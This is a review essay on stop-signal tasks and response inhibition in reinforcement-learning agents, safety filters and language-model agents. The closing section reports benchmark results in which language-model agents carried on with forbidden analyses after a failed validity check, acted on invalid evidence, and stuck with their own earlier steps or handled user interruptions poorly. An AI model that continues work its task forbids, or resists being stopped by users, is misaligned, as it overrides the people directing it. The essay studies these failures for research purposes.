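SAC with inhibitory networks (SAC-I) divides situations into regular ones (R) and inhibitory ones (I). Each kind has its own critic, replay buffer and temperature. The regular critic comes from the agent that can already land, and the inhibitory critic starts from scratch. With *k* standing for R or I, the critics and temperatures minimise

J_Q(k) = E[½(Qₖ(s, a) − (rₖ + γV(s′)))²], over samples from buffer *k*

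J_α(k) = E[−αₖ log π(a | s) − αₖH₀], over situations of kind *k*

The second formula raises a temperature when the policy's entropy in those situations is below the target H₀ and lowers it when the entropy is above. The agent can thus keep experimenting near the bomb while it lands in its usual way elsewhere. There is still only one policy, which learns from both critics:

J_π = Σₖ E[αₖ log π(a | s) − Qₖ(s, a)]

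Training proceeds as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action.
2. A switch classifies the situation as regular or inhibitory.
3. The program stores the step, with the matching reward, in the matching buffer.
4. Each critic and each temperature learns from its own kind of situation.
5. The policy learns from the regular critic in regular situations and from the inhibitory critic in the others.

Ide and colleagues tried three switches. The first selects the inhibitory critic when the lander is above the bomb and within 0.3 of its centre, and the second selects it whenever a bomb is present. The third is a separate agent, with its own critics, that learns from the rewards when to switch.

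The switch determines which critic trains the policy but does not interrupt an action. After training, the policy flies the lander without either critic, so the agent has no separate stop process that could race against a go process. Ide and colleagues based the two critics on the race model and emphasise its assumption that going and stopping are independent. But that assumption is about how long the two processes take within a trial, while the critics are independent only in what they learn from.

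### How much faster the agent learned

The original agent needed about 250,000 steps to reach an average reward of 200, which Ide and colleagues counted as having learned to land. They then trained several agents on the task with the bomb, using five random seeds (different starting points for the random numbers in training).

| Agent | Steps on the task with the bomb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC, from scratch | More than 1,250,000 | Learned the task |
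| Standard SAC, retrained | About 500,000 | Landed and avoided the bomb in most episodes |
| Full SAC-I, retrained | About 300,000 | Average reward of 200 |

The two retrained agents took about 750,000 and 550,000 steps in total, including the original training. SAC-I learned fastest with both the separate buffers and the separate temperatures.

The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to the standard agent. All three agents received an extra penalty for coming close to the bomb:

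−10,000 × (distance − 0.3)⁴

The extra penalty is 1 point at a distance of 0.2 from the bomb, 16 at 0.1 and 81 at the centre. It was meant to help the agents learn, but the standard agent learned better without it, and SAC-I learned about equally fast with or without it. Beyond 0.3, the formula's penalty grows with distance, which makes no sense for avoiding a bomb. Ide and colleagues state a limit of 0.3 for SAC-I but none for the standard agent, so the formula may have caused some of the standard agent's difficulty. Without the extra penalty, SAC-I still learned faster than the standard agent, but by a smaller margin. The learned switch did as well as a fixed rule of switching whenever a bomb was present.

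### Slowing down or reacting to the bomb

Ide and colleagues also varied how often the bomb appeared. SAC-I took about 200,000 steps to reach an average reward of 200 when the bomb appeared in 25% of episodes, 300,000 at 50% and 600,000 at 75%. The standard agent's reward fell sharply about 50,000 steps into retraining at 75%, and less sharply at 50%, probably because learning to avoid the bomb interfered with landing. Both agents eventually reached similar rewards, though a gap remained at 50%.

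Ide and colleagues consider it likely that the two agents had learned different strategies. In their account, the standard agent slowed down from the start of every episode if bombs were frequent, much as people do when stop signals are common. SAC-I landed in the same way at every frequency and changed course only when a bomb appeared. They report no speeds, but could check this explanation by comparing how fast each agent descends before the bomb appears.

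Slowing down would also help the lander, but for a different reason than it helps people. A slower lander has more time to steer after the bomb appears, and less speed to lose. It can't wait for the signal, as people can, because the bomb appears at a certain height however long the descent takes. Taking 100 extra frames lowers the score by only 10 points, compared with 150 for hitting the bomb, so slowing down could easily be worthwhile.

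### Is it a stop-signal task?

The lander task shares some features with the stop-signal task. The agent can't know about the bomb in advance, many episodes have none, and the agent is already moving when the bomb appears. But the agent then steers around the bomb and lands, so it changes its action without cancelling it. The lander task is therefore closer to the stop-change task, in which people must make a different response after a second signal, or to Vince's 1948 pointer experiment.

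Ide and colleagues define SSRT but do not measure it. "Faster" in their title refers to the number of training steps, and an agent that learns to avoid bombs in fewer steps need not react to them any sooner. They also do not vary the stop-signal delay, so there is no inhibition function. The bomb's height varies, which gives the lander more room in some episodes than in others, but they do not report success rates by height. The bomb is also perfectly clear to the agent, since four numbers change at once and without noise, whereas people need much of their stopping time to recognise the signal.

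Researchers have also measured this kind of timing in artificial agents. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares 10 trained agents, which moved a simulated two-joint arm, with 13 people making similar reaches. The agents had to interpret noisy information that arrived over time. Like the people, they sometimes changed their choice during a reach. Their response times could be compared with human ones, although the scales differed.

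### The same method in flight and on foot

Choi, Filter and colleagues, including Ide, applied SAC-I to a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, in *Soft Actor Critic with Inhibitory Networks for Retraining UAV Controllers Faster* (2022). They first trained the quadcopter to take off and hover at a target point above it, then added episodes in which an obstacle appeared at random after the start. SAC-I learned the new task up to five times faster than standard SAC. Again, the quadcopter had to go around the obstacle and reach the target, so the study adds evidence about retraining but none about cancelling an action.

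In a second experiment by Ide and colleagues, a two-legged robot that could walk on flat ground had to learn to cross holes and blocks. Episodes on flat ground were the go trials, and episodes with obstacles were the stop trials. The inhibitory critic learned from an additional penalty for getting stuck, so it trained the robot to keep moving rather than to stop. When 70% or 90% of the episodes had obstacles, both versions of SAC-I learned to cross them and the standard agent did not. Training was steadier when a learned network also adjusted the size of the penalty.

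Ide and colleagues had to remove the usual 100-point penalty for falling because it often made the robot stand still in front of a block. If they had measured only how often the robot stopped, this failure would have counted as perfect performance.

Lam and Chhabra (2025), in *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions*, used a similar arrangement for a simulated robot arm on a spacecraft. The arm first learned to follow a moving target in about 1,200 episodes. They then froze the critics for this task, added new ones for avoiding collisions and trained a new policy on a weighted sum of the old and new critics. This took only 200 to 300 episodes. However, the target no longer moved and they had also changed how the agent sampled its memories, so it is unclear how much the extra critics helped. The obstacle was there from the start, so the arm could plan around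 it and had no sudden signal to react to.

### Safety filters as response inhibition

SAC-I builds the response to danger into the policy. Engineers can instead leave the policy unchanged and add a safety filter, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines as an automatic mechanism that monitors a system and modifies its intended actions when it detects a risk. *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) presents such a filter as a form of response inhibition, in which the learned action is the habitual response and the filter replaces that action when it is unsafe.

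The filter relies on a backup policy that Lederer and colleagues train only to avoid danger. Let V(x) be the total discounted cost to expect from state *x* if the backup policy takes over there, where the cost is high in or near unsafe states. At each step the main policy proposes an action π(x), and the filter looks for the action *u* that solves

minimise ‖π(x) − u‖, subject to R_β[V(x′)] ≤ ξ

x′ is the uncertain state that follows *u*. The filter thus makes the smallest change to the proposed action that leaves the backup policy in a good enough position. If the proposed action already meets the condition, nothing changes.

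R_β is a risk operator, which gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does:

R_β[C] = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)]

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of a cost of 1 and a 10% chance of a cost of 11, for an average cost of 2. R_β is 2.6 if β is 0.1 and 8.7 if β is 1. With a limit ξ of 5, the filter would allow the action if β is 0.1 and change it if β is 1. A very large β makes R_β depend only on the worst case. Lederer and colleagues chose this approach because psychologists have linked response inhibition to people's willingness to take risks.

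They also prove a bound on the chance of leaving the safe region in one step:

δ = exp(β(ξ − ξ̄))

Every state with an expected cost of up to ξ̄ is safe, so ξ̄ − ξ is a safety margin. With β at 1 and a margin of 3, the chance of becoming unsafe is at most 5% per step, which guarantees only about a 0.6% chance of staying safe for 100 steps (0.95¹⁰⁰). With a margin of 10, that chance is at least 99.5%. If the designer raises β or the margin too far, no action meets the condition, and the controller becomes what Lederer and colleagues call "too phobic to act".

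Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated running robot that earns more reward the faster it runs, and imposed a speed limit of 2. The backup policy learned to run backwards, which kept its velocity as far from the limit as possible. As expected, a higher β or a lower ξ led to fewer violations but less reward. With the loosest settings, the robot broke the limit about as often as it did without the filter but earned clearly less, which they interpret as a sign that its violations were smaller. They averaged the results for each setting over only three random seeds and 100 steps.

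The filter inhibits a response in the broad sense that it overrides what the agent would otherwise do. But the test has no stop signal, because the speed limit always applies. The filter also checks each action before the robot carries it out, which is restraint, although a series of such checks can end a longer movement partway through. If a stop signal did appear, the filter could react in the same step that it registered the danger. The measured stopping time would then consist mostly of sensor delays and the robot's momentum, which correspond to visuomotor deadtime in people.

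### Policies that learn to live with a filter

When a safety filter stops an agent, the policy itself may not have learned to stop. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes how a policy that does not account for its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, which the filter keeps correcting, so that the agent jitters back and forth. The paper proposes using the same filter during and after training, so that the policy learns which actions take effect.

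*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same approach for robots in a competitive game. Its filter searches for the nearest action that a learned critic rates as safe, and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. The policy trains with these corrections and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. This resembles proactive control in people, since the agent adjusts in advance to need fewer interventions. A low number of interventions is therefore ambiguous, because the policy may have learned to act more safely or to rely on the filter for the dangers that remain.

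The filter can be a learning agent too. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it earns 1 point for each step in the safe region and loses 1/(1 − γ) points for leaving it, which is 100 points if γ is 0.99. A further penalty for large corrections keeps it from constantly taking over. This balance is similar to the one in Shenoy and Yu's cost model, which also penalizes stopping too readily.

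*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) extended the 2023 filter to several agents that cannot coordinate their actions. Each agent first assumes that the others will do the worst possible thing. If it finds no safe action under that assumption, it stays close to a known safe policy. In one simulation, two agents pulled a shared mass to position 1.75, and nothing was allowed to go beyond 2. The agents often overshot the limit without the filter but slowed down in time with it. Lederer and colleagues no longer describe the filter as response inhibition, and the method does not depend on that comparison.

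### A driving agent with an emergency brake

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, combine a learned switch with a filter, and come closer to a stop-signal test than the lander study in one respect, because they measure a reaction time. Their simulated car has one policy for ordinary driving and another for emergency braking, which they model on the hyperdirect pathway. At each step, the agent imagines several possible futures and calculates a fear signal between 0 and 1 from the risk of collision and its own uncertainty. The signal feeds two running totals, named after noradrenaline and serotonin:

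new N = η_N × N + γ_N × fear

new S = η_S × S + γ_S × (1 − fear)

The car brakes when a weighted difference between the two totals favours N. Because the totals carry over from step to step, the switch to braking takes time. With both η at 0.8, both γ at 0.2 and equal weights, a calm agent whose fear jumps from 0 to 1 switches after four steps, or about 0.4 seconds in this simulation. Training adjusts η and γ, so the agent can learn how quickly to switch.

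In one scene, another car suddenly turns in from the side after 39 seconds, and in a harder one, two cars do so after 43 and 45 seconds. These times never change, which makes the cars less of a surprise than a stop signal should be, although the agent's observations don't include a clock. Rong and colleagues measured recovery time, the average time the car took to react once a collision was close. It was 0.46 seconds in the first scene and 0.53 in the second. SafeAuto, a driving system based on a language model that also processes images, had the same recovery times, so the brain-inspired switch did not clearly speed up reactions.

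Recovery time isn't an SSRT either, because it starts when a collision is close, not when the other car appears, and Rong and colleagues calculate it only from observed reactions, without a race model. They also tested the two policies separately in the first of these scenes. The full system avoided a collision in 97.6% of episodes, the ordinary driving policy alone in 97.3% and the braking policy alone in 93.3%. With 450 episodes per version, the difference between the first two is a single episode. But the full system finished the course in 22 seconds, compared with 30 for the ordinary policy, so the main benefit of the emergency brake was that the car could drive faster.

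## What a fair stop-signal test of an agent requires

Robertazzi and colleagues report a stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) for their agent, and Rong and colleagues report a recovery time for their simulated car. Neither is easy to compare with a person's, because much of an agent's stopping time depends on how its designer built the simulation.

### An agent with a known stopping time

Suppose an agent chooses an action at every 50-millisecond step. It starts to move when the go signal appears, and the movement ends at step 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 with equal probability. The simulator shows the agent everything one step late, and the agent can't cancel the last step of a movement. The agent therefore can't cancel a movement that ends within two steps of the stop signal, but it cancels any movement that would end later.

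If the stop signal appears at step 4, the agent fails to cancel only the movements that end at step 6, which make up 20% of all movements. The 20th percentile of go times is step 6, so the integration method gives an SSRT of 6 − 4 = 2 steps, or 100 milliseconds. The table also includes other stop-signal delays and two variants of the agent, one that waits two steps longer before it moves and one that misses one stop signal in five.

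| Stop signal at | Basic agent: escapes, SSRT | Waiting agent: escapes, SSRT | Agent that misses signals: escapes, SSRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0%, none | 0%, none | 20%, 5 steps |
| Step 3 | 0%, none | 0%, none | 20%, 3 steps |
| Step 4 | 20%, 2 steps | 0%, none | 36%, 3 steps |
| Step 5 | 40%, 2 steps | 0%, none | 52%, 3 steps |
| Step 6 | 60%, 2 steps | 20%, 2 steps | 68%, 3 steps |
| Step 7 | 80%, 2 steps | 40%, 2 steps | 84%, 3 steps |

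The basic agent's SSRT depends on the delay and the length of a step, both of which the designer chose. It would therefore be careless to report that the agent stops twice as fast as a person, even though people usually need 200 milliseconds or more to stop a key press. With steps of 20 milliseconds, the same agent would have an SSRT of 40 milliseconds.

The waiting agent never fails when the signal comes at step 4, so it looks better than the basic agent by success rate. But the two agents have the same SSRT, which a researcher can calculate for the waiting agent only at later delays. The average delay that a staircase settles on would also be misleading, because it would be two steps longer for the waiting agent. Studies of people can have the same problem. For example, in a planned drug trial, *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026), the primary outcome of the stop-signal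 task is the stop-signal delay itself, which increases if participants merely slow down.

The third agent fails on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% of stop trials when the signal comes at step 4. The 36th percentile of its go times is step 7, so its SSRT is 3 steps. The basic agent's is 2, although both stop equally fast when they notice the signal. Part of this difference comes from the coarse time steps. If movements could end at any moment within the same range, missing one signal in five would add about 40 milliseconds to the SSRT instead of 50. Missing one in a hundred would add only 2 milliseconds, but with 50-millisecond steps even that can raise the estimate from 2 steps to 3. Steps should therefore be short compared with the spread of the agent's go times.

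### Delays that the designer should declare

Most simulations pause while the agent computes its next action, so a huge network and a tiny one can have the same reaction time in steps even if one takes a hundred times longer to run. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) presented *Psychlab*, a virtual psychology laboratory for reinforcement learning agents, which measures reaction times in game steps. The game runs at 60 steps per second for human players, and their reaction times in steps would be different at 30. Leibo and colleagues conclude that only qualitative comparisons between human and agent reaction times are appropriate.

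A designer can make the comparison more meaningful by building in delays and stating them in milliseconds. Readers can't infer these delays from the SSRT alone, since the agent in the example would have the same SSRT if it saw everything two steps late but could cancel a movement up to the very end. A report should give the delay before the agent sees a signal, the delay before its action takes effect, and the SSRT with and without these delays. Subtracting them is like subtracting visuomotor deadtime in people, except that the designer knows the delays exactly.

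Delays also change what an agent can learn. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the observation describes the present situation. If observations arrive *d* steps late, the usual remedy is to give the agent its own recent actions as well:

Iₜ = (oₜ₋d, aₜ₋d, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here o is an observation and a is an action. If the delay is constant and the observations are otherwise complete, Iₜ contains everything the agent could know about the present, and the ordinary learning methods work again. But the agent has more to learn, because with three possible actions and a delay of four steps, each observation can come with 81 different sequences of recent actions.

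Remembering its last action helps an agent with going much more than with stopping. The agent can work out where its arm is now, even if it sees the arm one step late, but it can't work out that a stop signal has just appeared, because nothing it did caused the signal. People seem to compensate for predictable changes similarly. Wispinski (2023), in *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents*, reports that when people used a changing but predictable stimulus to reach for targets, their movements reflected its current state despite the delays in their nerves and muscles. A fair test therefore needs stop signals at unpredictable times, so that the agent can't learn to compensate for the delay that the designer added.

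### Signals that take time to recognise

An agent with perfectly clear observations can recognise a stop signal in a single step, as the lander could with the bomb's coordinates. The SSRT then consists almost entirely of the simulator's delays. Making the signal noisy gives the agent a reason to observe for longer.

Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of receiving a hint of the stop signal at each step after it appears. When there is no stop signal, it has a 10% chance of receiving a false hint at each step. If the agent stops at the first hint, it needs 1.4 steps on average to recognise a real signal, but it also stops by mistake on 57% of go trials that last eight steps. If it waits for two hints in a row, it needs 3.5 steps on average and stops by mistake on 6% of those trials. Part of the stopping time now depends on how the agent balances speed against error, which is closer to what researchers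 hope to measure in people.

Surrounding the stop signal with other objects may not slow an agent's response to it. Leibo and colleagues tested UNREAL, a deep reinforcement learning agent, on a visual search task. People took longer to find a target defined by a combination of features when there were more items on the screen, but UNREAL's reaction time stayed the same, as expected of a network that processes the whole image at once. Clutter could still make such an agent miss the stop signal more often. Noise that changes from step to step is more useful, because the agent can gain information by waiting.

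There is good evidence that agents can learn to use this information. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, agents had to report whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Only some of the dots moved together, while the rest jumped to random positions. In simulation, an ideal observer could reach at most 80.3% accuracy from a single step of motion. The agents that answered with a simulated eye movement reached 93.3%, so they must have combined several steps. Agents trained only on dots without noise did no better on average than the one-step limit.

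These agents had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. Agents without it also beat the one-step limit and learned faster, but their internal activity suggested that they waited for one unusually clear sample instead of adding up the evidence. The two kinds of agent behaved so similarly that the researchers had to look inside the networks to find the difference. Researchers who report only success rates in a stop-signal study could easily miss such a difference too.

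The researchers acknowledge that they simulated the agents with "no neural or motor delays or noise", and that response times were short and varied little as a result. This limits comparisons with people, because an agent may weigh evidence much as a monkey does and still have reaction times that mostly reflect the simulator. The simulation also had its own timing rules. For example, the simulated arm in one version could not move until the network had received four frames of moving dots, about 67 milliseconds at 60 frames per second.

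### Movements that can be interrupted

As in the simple reinforcement learning version of the task, an agent can cancel an action only if the action takes several steps. In the simulated arm, for example, the agent controls the forces at the shoulder and elbow, and the fingertip must move 30 centimetres to a target, so a stop signal could arrive at any point along the way.

The arm experiment had no stop signal. When an agent changed its mind, its hand turned towards the other target and touched it instead. These changes of mind corrected mistakes more often than they caused them, although the evidence for this was much weaker for the 10 agents (p = 0.048) than for the 13 people (p = 0.00003). The changes show that the agents kept using new information after they had started to move, which stopping also requires. Adding a signal that means "touch neither target" would turn the experiment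 into a test of cancellation.

The researcher should also record the whole movement to see whether the hand had left its starting position when the signal came. With people, this requires electrodes on the muscles, but a simulator can save the forces at every step.

### What waiting should cost

The designer can use a much smaller penalty for waiting when stop signals are rare. In the worked example, suppose that a correct response or a correct stop earns 1 point, that the agent loses *c* points on go trials for each step before the end of the movement, and that stop signals appear on 25% of trials. Waiting one step longer prevents at most 20% of failures, so per trial it gains at most 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 points and loses 0.75*c*. Waiting is therefore never worthwhile if *c* is more than about 0.067. If stop signals appear on half of all trials, the gain is at most 0.1 and the loss is 0.5*c*,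 so *c* has to be more than 0.2.

Leibo and colleagues tried several reward schemes, including one that took points away for wrong answers, and found that learning was slower and less stable than with a reward of 1 for each correct trial. An alternative to a penalty is to lower the discount factor γ, which made agents respond faster and make more errors in the study with the moving dots. The researcher could train several agents with different values of γ and compare their SSRTs. If stopping speed is a separate ability, the SSRTs should be similar even when go times differ.

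A staircase does not prevent an agent from learning to wait for the stop signal during training. The computer sets the delay before each trial, so on any single trial the agent still benefits from waiting. The agent learns to wait a little longer, the staircase lengthens the delay, and the agent learns to wait longer again. Without a large enough penalty for waiting, this continues until the agent's response times reach the deadline. It is safer to choose delays at random during training and use a staircase only afterwards, when the network no longer changes.

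### Agents that learn the schedule

If the signal always appears at step 4, an agent can learn to wait until step 5, check for a signal and then move. It can do this without an explicit memory. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce an interval of 167 to 1,667 milliseconds between two flashes by waiting that long after the second flash before looking at a target.

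Agents with a recurrent layer learned this timing task almost perfectly. Agents without one learned more slowly and were less accurate, but still did surprisingly well. They moved their gaze along a fixed path after the first flash, so its position indicated how much time had passed. An agent in a stop-signal task could use its own movement to track time in the same way, for instance by moving slowly through the period when signals usually come. Testing with many different delays makes this strategy less useful, and recordings of the agent's movement would reveal it.

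Deverett and colleagues also tested the agents on intervals that had not occurred in training. The recurrent agents did well on intervals between and beyond the trained ones, and the other agents did worse. A stop-signal test should likewise leave some delays out of training. In the worked example, the designer could train the agent with signals at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 and test it at steps 3, 5 and 7. An agent that has learned to respond to the signal whenever it comes should produce a smooth inhibition function. An agent that has only learned to check at certain steps would fail more often at the new delays.

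### Missed signals, and a check that only simulations allow

The simplest way to check whether an agent misses stop signals, the equivalent of trigger failures in people, is to present some signals very early. In the worked example, the agent that misses one signal in five still fails on 20% of stop trials when the signal comes at step 1. Its calculated SSRT also falls from 5 steps to 3 as the delay increases, a sign that the simple calculation is wrong.

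In a simulation, the researcher can also measure stopping more directly by saving a trial just before the stop signal, letting it continue without the signal, and then rerunning it from the saved point with the signal and the same random numbers. The first run shows when the movement would have ended, which researchers can't observe in people. Repeating the trial with the signal at each possible step shows the last step at which the agent can still cancel the movement. The basic agent always cancels it when the signal comes three steps before the movement would have ended, and never when the signal comes two steps before.

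Researchers can use the same pairs of runs to test context independence, the assumption that the stop signal does not affect the go process. When the agent fails to cancel a movement, the assumption holds if the movement ends at the same step with and without the signal, but if it ends later with the signal, the agent slowed down without stopping. Researchers could therefore check in agents an assumption they have disputed for years in people, and they would need to report an SSRT only for comparison with human data.

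An agent that fails to stop may or may not have registered the signal. In the moving-dots study, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict an agent's choice from the activity in its recurrent layer. A similar classifier could estimate whether the network had registered a stop signal. If the classifier can detect the signal in the network's activity on a failed trial, the agent probably registered it and continued anyway, perhaps because it expected more reward for finishing the movement. This evidence is indirect, because a classifier may pick up information that the rest of the network does not use.

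Simulated trials are easy to run, but a thousand trials from one trained network still come from one subject. Training the same design again from different random starting values can produce an agent with a different strategy. The moving-dots study used 10 separately trained copies of most of its agents and tested each copy on 500 trials per condition, which is a reasonable example for a stop-signal study to follow.

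### A trained cue and a new one

A person new to the task can stop after a minute of instructions, but an agent may need hundreds of thousands of trials to learn that a red cross means "stop". Leibo and colleagues compare this with training monkeys. After months of practice, a monkey may rely on slow habit learning that plays no part in a one-hour human experiment. An agent that has seen a million red crosses may likewise have a quick, specialised response to them and no general ability to interrupt what it is doing.

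Some models don't have to learn the stop signal. In Wiecki and Frank's network, the signal activates its own input units, which connect directly to the simulated frontal area that stops the movement. This is acceptable in a model of how stopping works once the brain has recognised the signal, but such a network can't show how an agent learns what a signal means.

To find out how general the ability is, researchers can change the signal in stages:

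| Test signal | What a successful stop suggests |
|---|---|
| The trained signal at a new delay | The agent has not just learned the schedule |
| The trained signal in a new colour or position | It recognises variants of the signal |
| A new signal, after a few rewarded examples | It can quickly connect a new cue to stopping |
| A new signal, explained in words | It can turn an instruction into a stop, if it understands language |

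An agent that has learned only from rewards cannot tell what an entirely new signal means, so its failure to stop for one would not show a lack of control. Stopping would not be clear evidence of control either, because some agents may freeze when anything unusual happens. The test therefore also needs new signals that the agent should ignore. An agent that stops for 90% of new stop signals and 85% of new harmless ones barely distinguishes between them.

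Researchers should separately report the number of trials an agent needs to learn a new cue and the agent's stopping speed, which the lander study did not measure.

Designers might also train an agent directly on human stopping data. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) trained language models on three other psychological tasks to match patterns in human behaviour, such as how often people repeat a choice after losing. Before training, their smallest model differed from people by an average of 0.86 standard deviations. Afterwards, the difference was 0.06 on the measures used in training, 0.32 on other measures from the same tasks and 0.73 on tasks it had not trained on. An agent trained to reproduce a human inhibition function could thus match it closely while remaining unlike people in other ways, so researchers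 should compare it with people on something it was not trained to match, such as the timing of its failed stops.

### Whether a standard test exists

Several collections of psychological tasks for artificial agents are available, and none of the four below provides a timed stop-signal task.

| Collection | Tasks | Why it does not measure stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| Psychlab (2018) | 8 visual and memory tasks | No stop-signal task |
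| NeuroGym | Dozens of tasks from neuroscience | Go/no-go but no stop-signal task among the built-in tasks |
| Rmus and colleagues (2026) | 30 tasks in a web browser | Neither task, and agents see single screenshots |
| MindGym (2026) | 25 tasks in text form | No timing |

Psychlab has most of what this test needs. The agent stands in front of a virtual monitor and responds by turning its gaze towards a target. In the timing study by Deverett and colleagues, each action shifted the gaze only slightly, so a stop signal could appear while the gaze was still moving towards the target. The software can show or remove an image after a set time, and its tasks use staircases. But the UNREAL agent failed to learn three of the tasks that Leibo and colleagues gave it, including one with moving dots. An agent of that kind might need to practise simpler versions first, as monkeys do.

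NeuroGym is a free toolkit for training neural networks on tasks from neuroscience. Its task documentation, *Environments*, includes a go/no-go task in which a stimulus appears for 500 milliseconds, followed by a 500-millisecond pause and then a response period. Because the stimulus indicates whether to respond long before the agent may do so, the task measures restraint rather than cancellation. Most of the tasks use steps of 100 milliseconds by default, which is too coarse for measuring how quickly an agent stops, since stopping takes people little more than 200 milliseconds. Experimenters can choose shorter steps, and NeuroGym includes short scripts that modify existing tasks, for example by letting the agent decide when to respond. A researcher could build a stop-signal task from these parts, but would have to add movements that last several steps.

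The two newer collections are for language models. Rmus and colleagues gave each model a screenshot and asked for an action, and they note that the models did badly on many tasks with continuous motion. A stop signal that appears a fraction of a second after the screenshot would never reach the model. *mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents MindGym, where the agent's choices determine what happens next. However, all of its tasks are untimed and in text, so they can show which action an agent chooses but not how quickly it could cancel one.

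No standard stop-signal benchmark for artificial agents seems to exist, so researchers have to build their own tests. Their results will be hard to compare if those tests use different delays, rewards and movements. The simulated arm from the moving-dots study may be the best place to start, since it already combines noisy observations, a network with memory and a movement that takes time. It would still need a stop signal, stated delays and a penalty for waiting.

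## Stopping in language-model agents, speech systems and robots

There is no standard stop-signal benchmark for current systems, but researchers have tested whether they stop partway through an analysis, a spoken reply, a chain of reasoning or a movement. A system that carries on may be unable to stop, or it may be able to stop but tend not to obey. The number of failures does not show which is true.

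### Analyses that should end early

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 language-model agents 97 data-analysis projects from industrial quality control. In one project, a factory wants to know whether its inspectors, who check circuit boards by eye, reject too many. The agent first has to use a statistic called kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) to check whether the inspectors agree with an answer key. The first check fails, the factory rewrites its inspection rules, and the agent checks again. In one version of the project, the second kappa is 0.94, so the agent should go on to analyse the rejects. In another, it is 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.60, and the agent should end the project because reject counts from unreliable inspectors mean little.

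In such a pair, called a matched fork, the agent is at the same point in the same project, and only the data determine whether it should continue. The benchmark has 40 matched forks, with 52 no-go decisions (the agent must stop or take another route) and 146 go decisions. An agent that always stopped would do well on the no-go decisions but fail the go decisions. On average, the 13 agents made 92% of the go decisions correctly and 19% of the no-go decisions.

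In the version with a kappa of 0.55, all 13 agents calculated the value correctly and then analysed the rejects anyway. GPT-6 Astra wrote that "the failed validation remains the decisive project finding" and ran four more analyses, which it labelled provisional. Under the scoring rules, any such analysis is an error, even if the final report draws no conclusion from it. Quality-control experts who reviewed a sample of 40 no-go decisions were more lenient, judging 50% of them correct, compared with 17% under the strict scoring. They estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of reports, so the agents often did forbidden work without relying on it.

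The 548 no-go errors also had different causes. In 201, the agent reported the failing value correctly. In most of the others, it calculated a wrong value, left the value out or never ran the check, which is more like missing a stop signal than ignoring one. Even in the 201, the agent may not have seen the failing value before running the forbidden analysis, because one script can run both the check and the analysis before the agent reads either result.

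The benchmark tests whether an agent can judge that a task should end, with no instruction to stop and no time limit on the decision. To stop correctly, the agent only has to avoid starting the forbidden analysis, not interrupt one already running.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, suggest one reason why agents carry on. They showed models web-search results that were clearly useless, so the right choice was to search again. The models stuck with the useless results more often when the conversation presented the search as their own than when it presented the same results as outside information. This also tests judgement, but a tendency to stick with its earlier steps could make an agent slow to abandon them when someone tells it to.

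Two other benchmarks come closer to testing an outside stop signal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes reasons to stop that exist before an agent starts from those that arise while it is working, much as psychologists distinguish restraint from cancellation. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users interrupt agents during long web tasks, for instance to revise the goal. Powerful models still had difficulty handling these interruptions.

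### Permission to stop

Peng and colleagues repeated the projects, this time telling the agents in an extra paragraph of instructions that a justified early stop counted as completing the project and that invalid further work earned nothing. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on no-go decisions rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on all go decisions fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 agents stayed below 50% on no-go decisions.

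Because the paragraph changes what the agent expects to earn, it could make the agent readier to stop without improving its judgement, much like a change of payoffs in Shenoy and Yu's cost model. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate such a change in bias from a gain in control. It assumes that the agent stops when the evidence against continuing exceeds some threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

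c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of no-go decisions on which the agent stops, F is the share of go decisions on which it wrongly stops, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve. A higher d′ means the agent distinguishes the two cases better, and a higher c means it is more reluctant to stop. If all of Astra's go errors were wrong stops, permission improved its control, raising d′ from 0.2 to 1.2, and made it readier to stop, lowering c from 0.8 to −0.2.

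But in some go errors, the agent correctly continued and then ran the wrong analysis. An agent with a d′ of 1.2 and a strong reluctance to stop would stop at 23% of no-go forks and only 2% of go forks. If nearly all of Astra's original go errors were wrong analyses rather than wrong stops, a change in bias could explain the whole improvement. The circuit-board project fits this explanation, since Astra had recognised the failed check before it had permission to stop.

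A preregistered replication compared Astra with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which permission had not helped, on 16 matched pairs of projects under five sets of instructions. The results at least rule out indiscriminate stopping by Astra. With permission, it made the right decision on both projects in an average of 10 pairs, up from 2.3 without it. An agent that ignored the data and stopped at random would be expected to get both right in at most four.

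| Instructions | Astra: no-go correct | Astra: go correct | DeepSeek: no-go correct | DeepSeek: go correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
| Permission in other words | 70% | 73% | 28% | 82% |
| Rule against analyses whose preconditions fail | 33% | 40% | 44% | 77% |
| The same rule, with automatic reminders | 47% | 50% | 49% | 81% |

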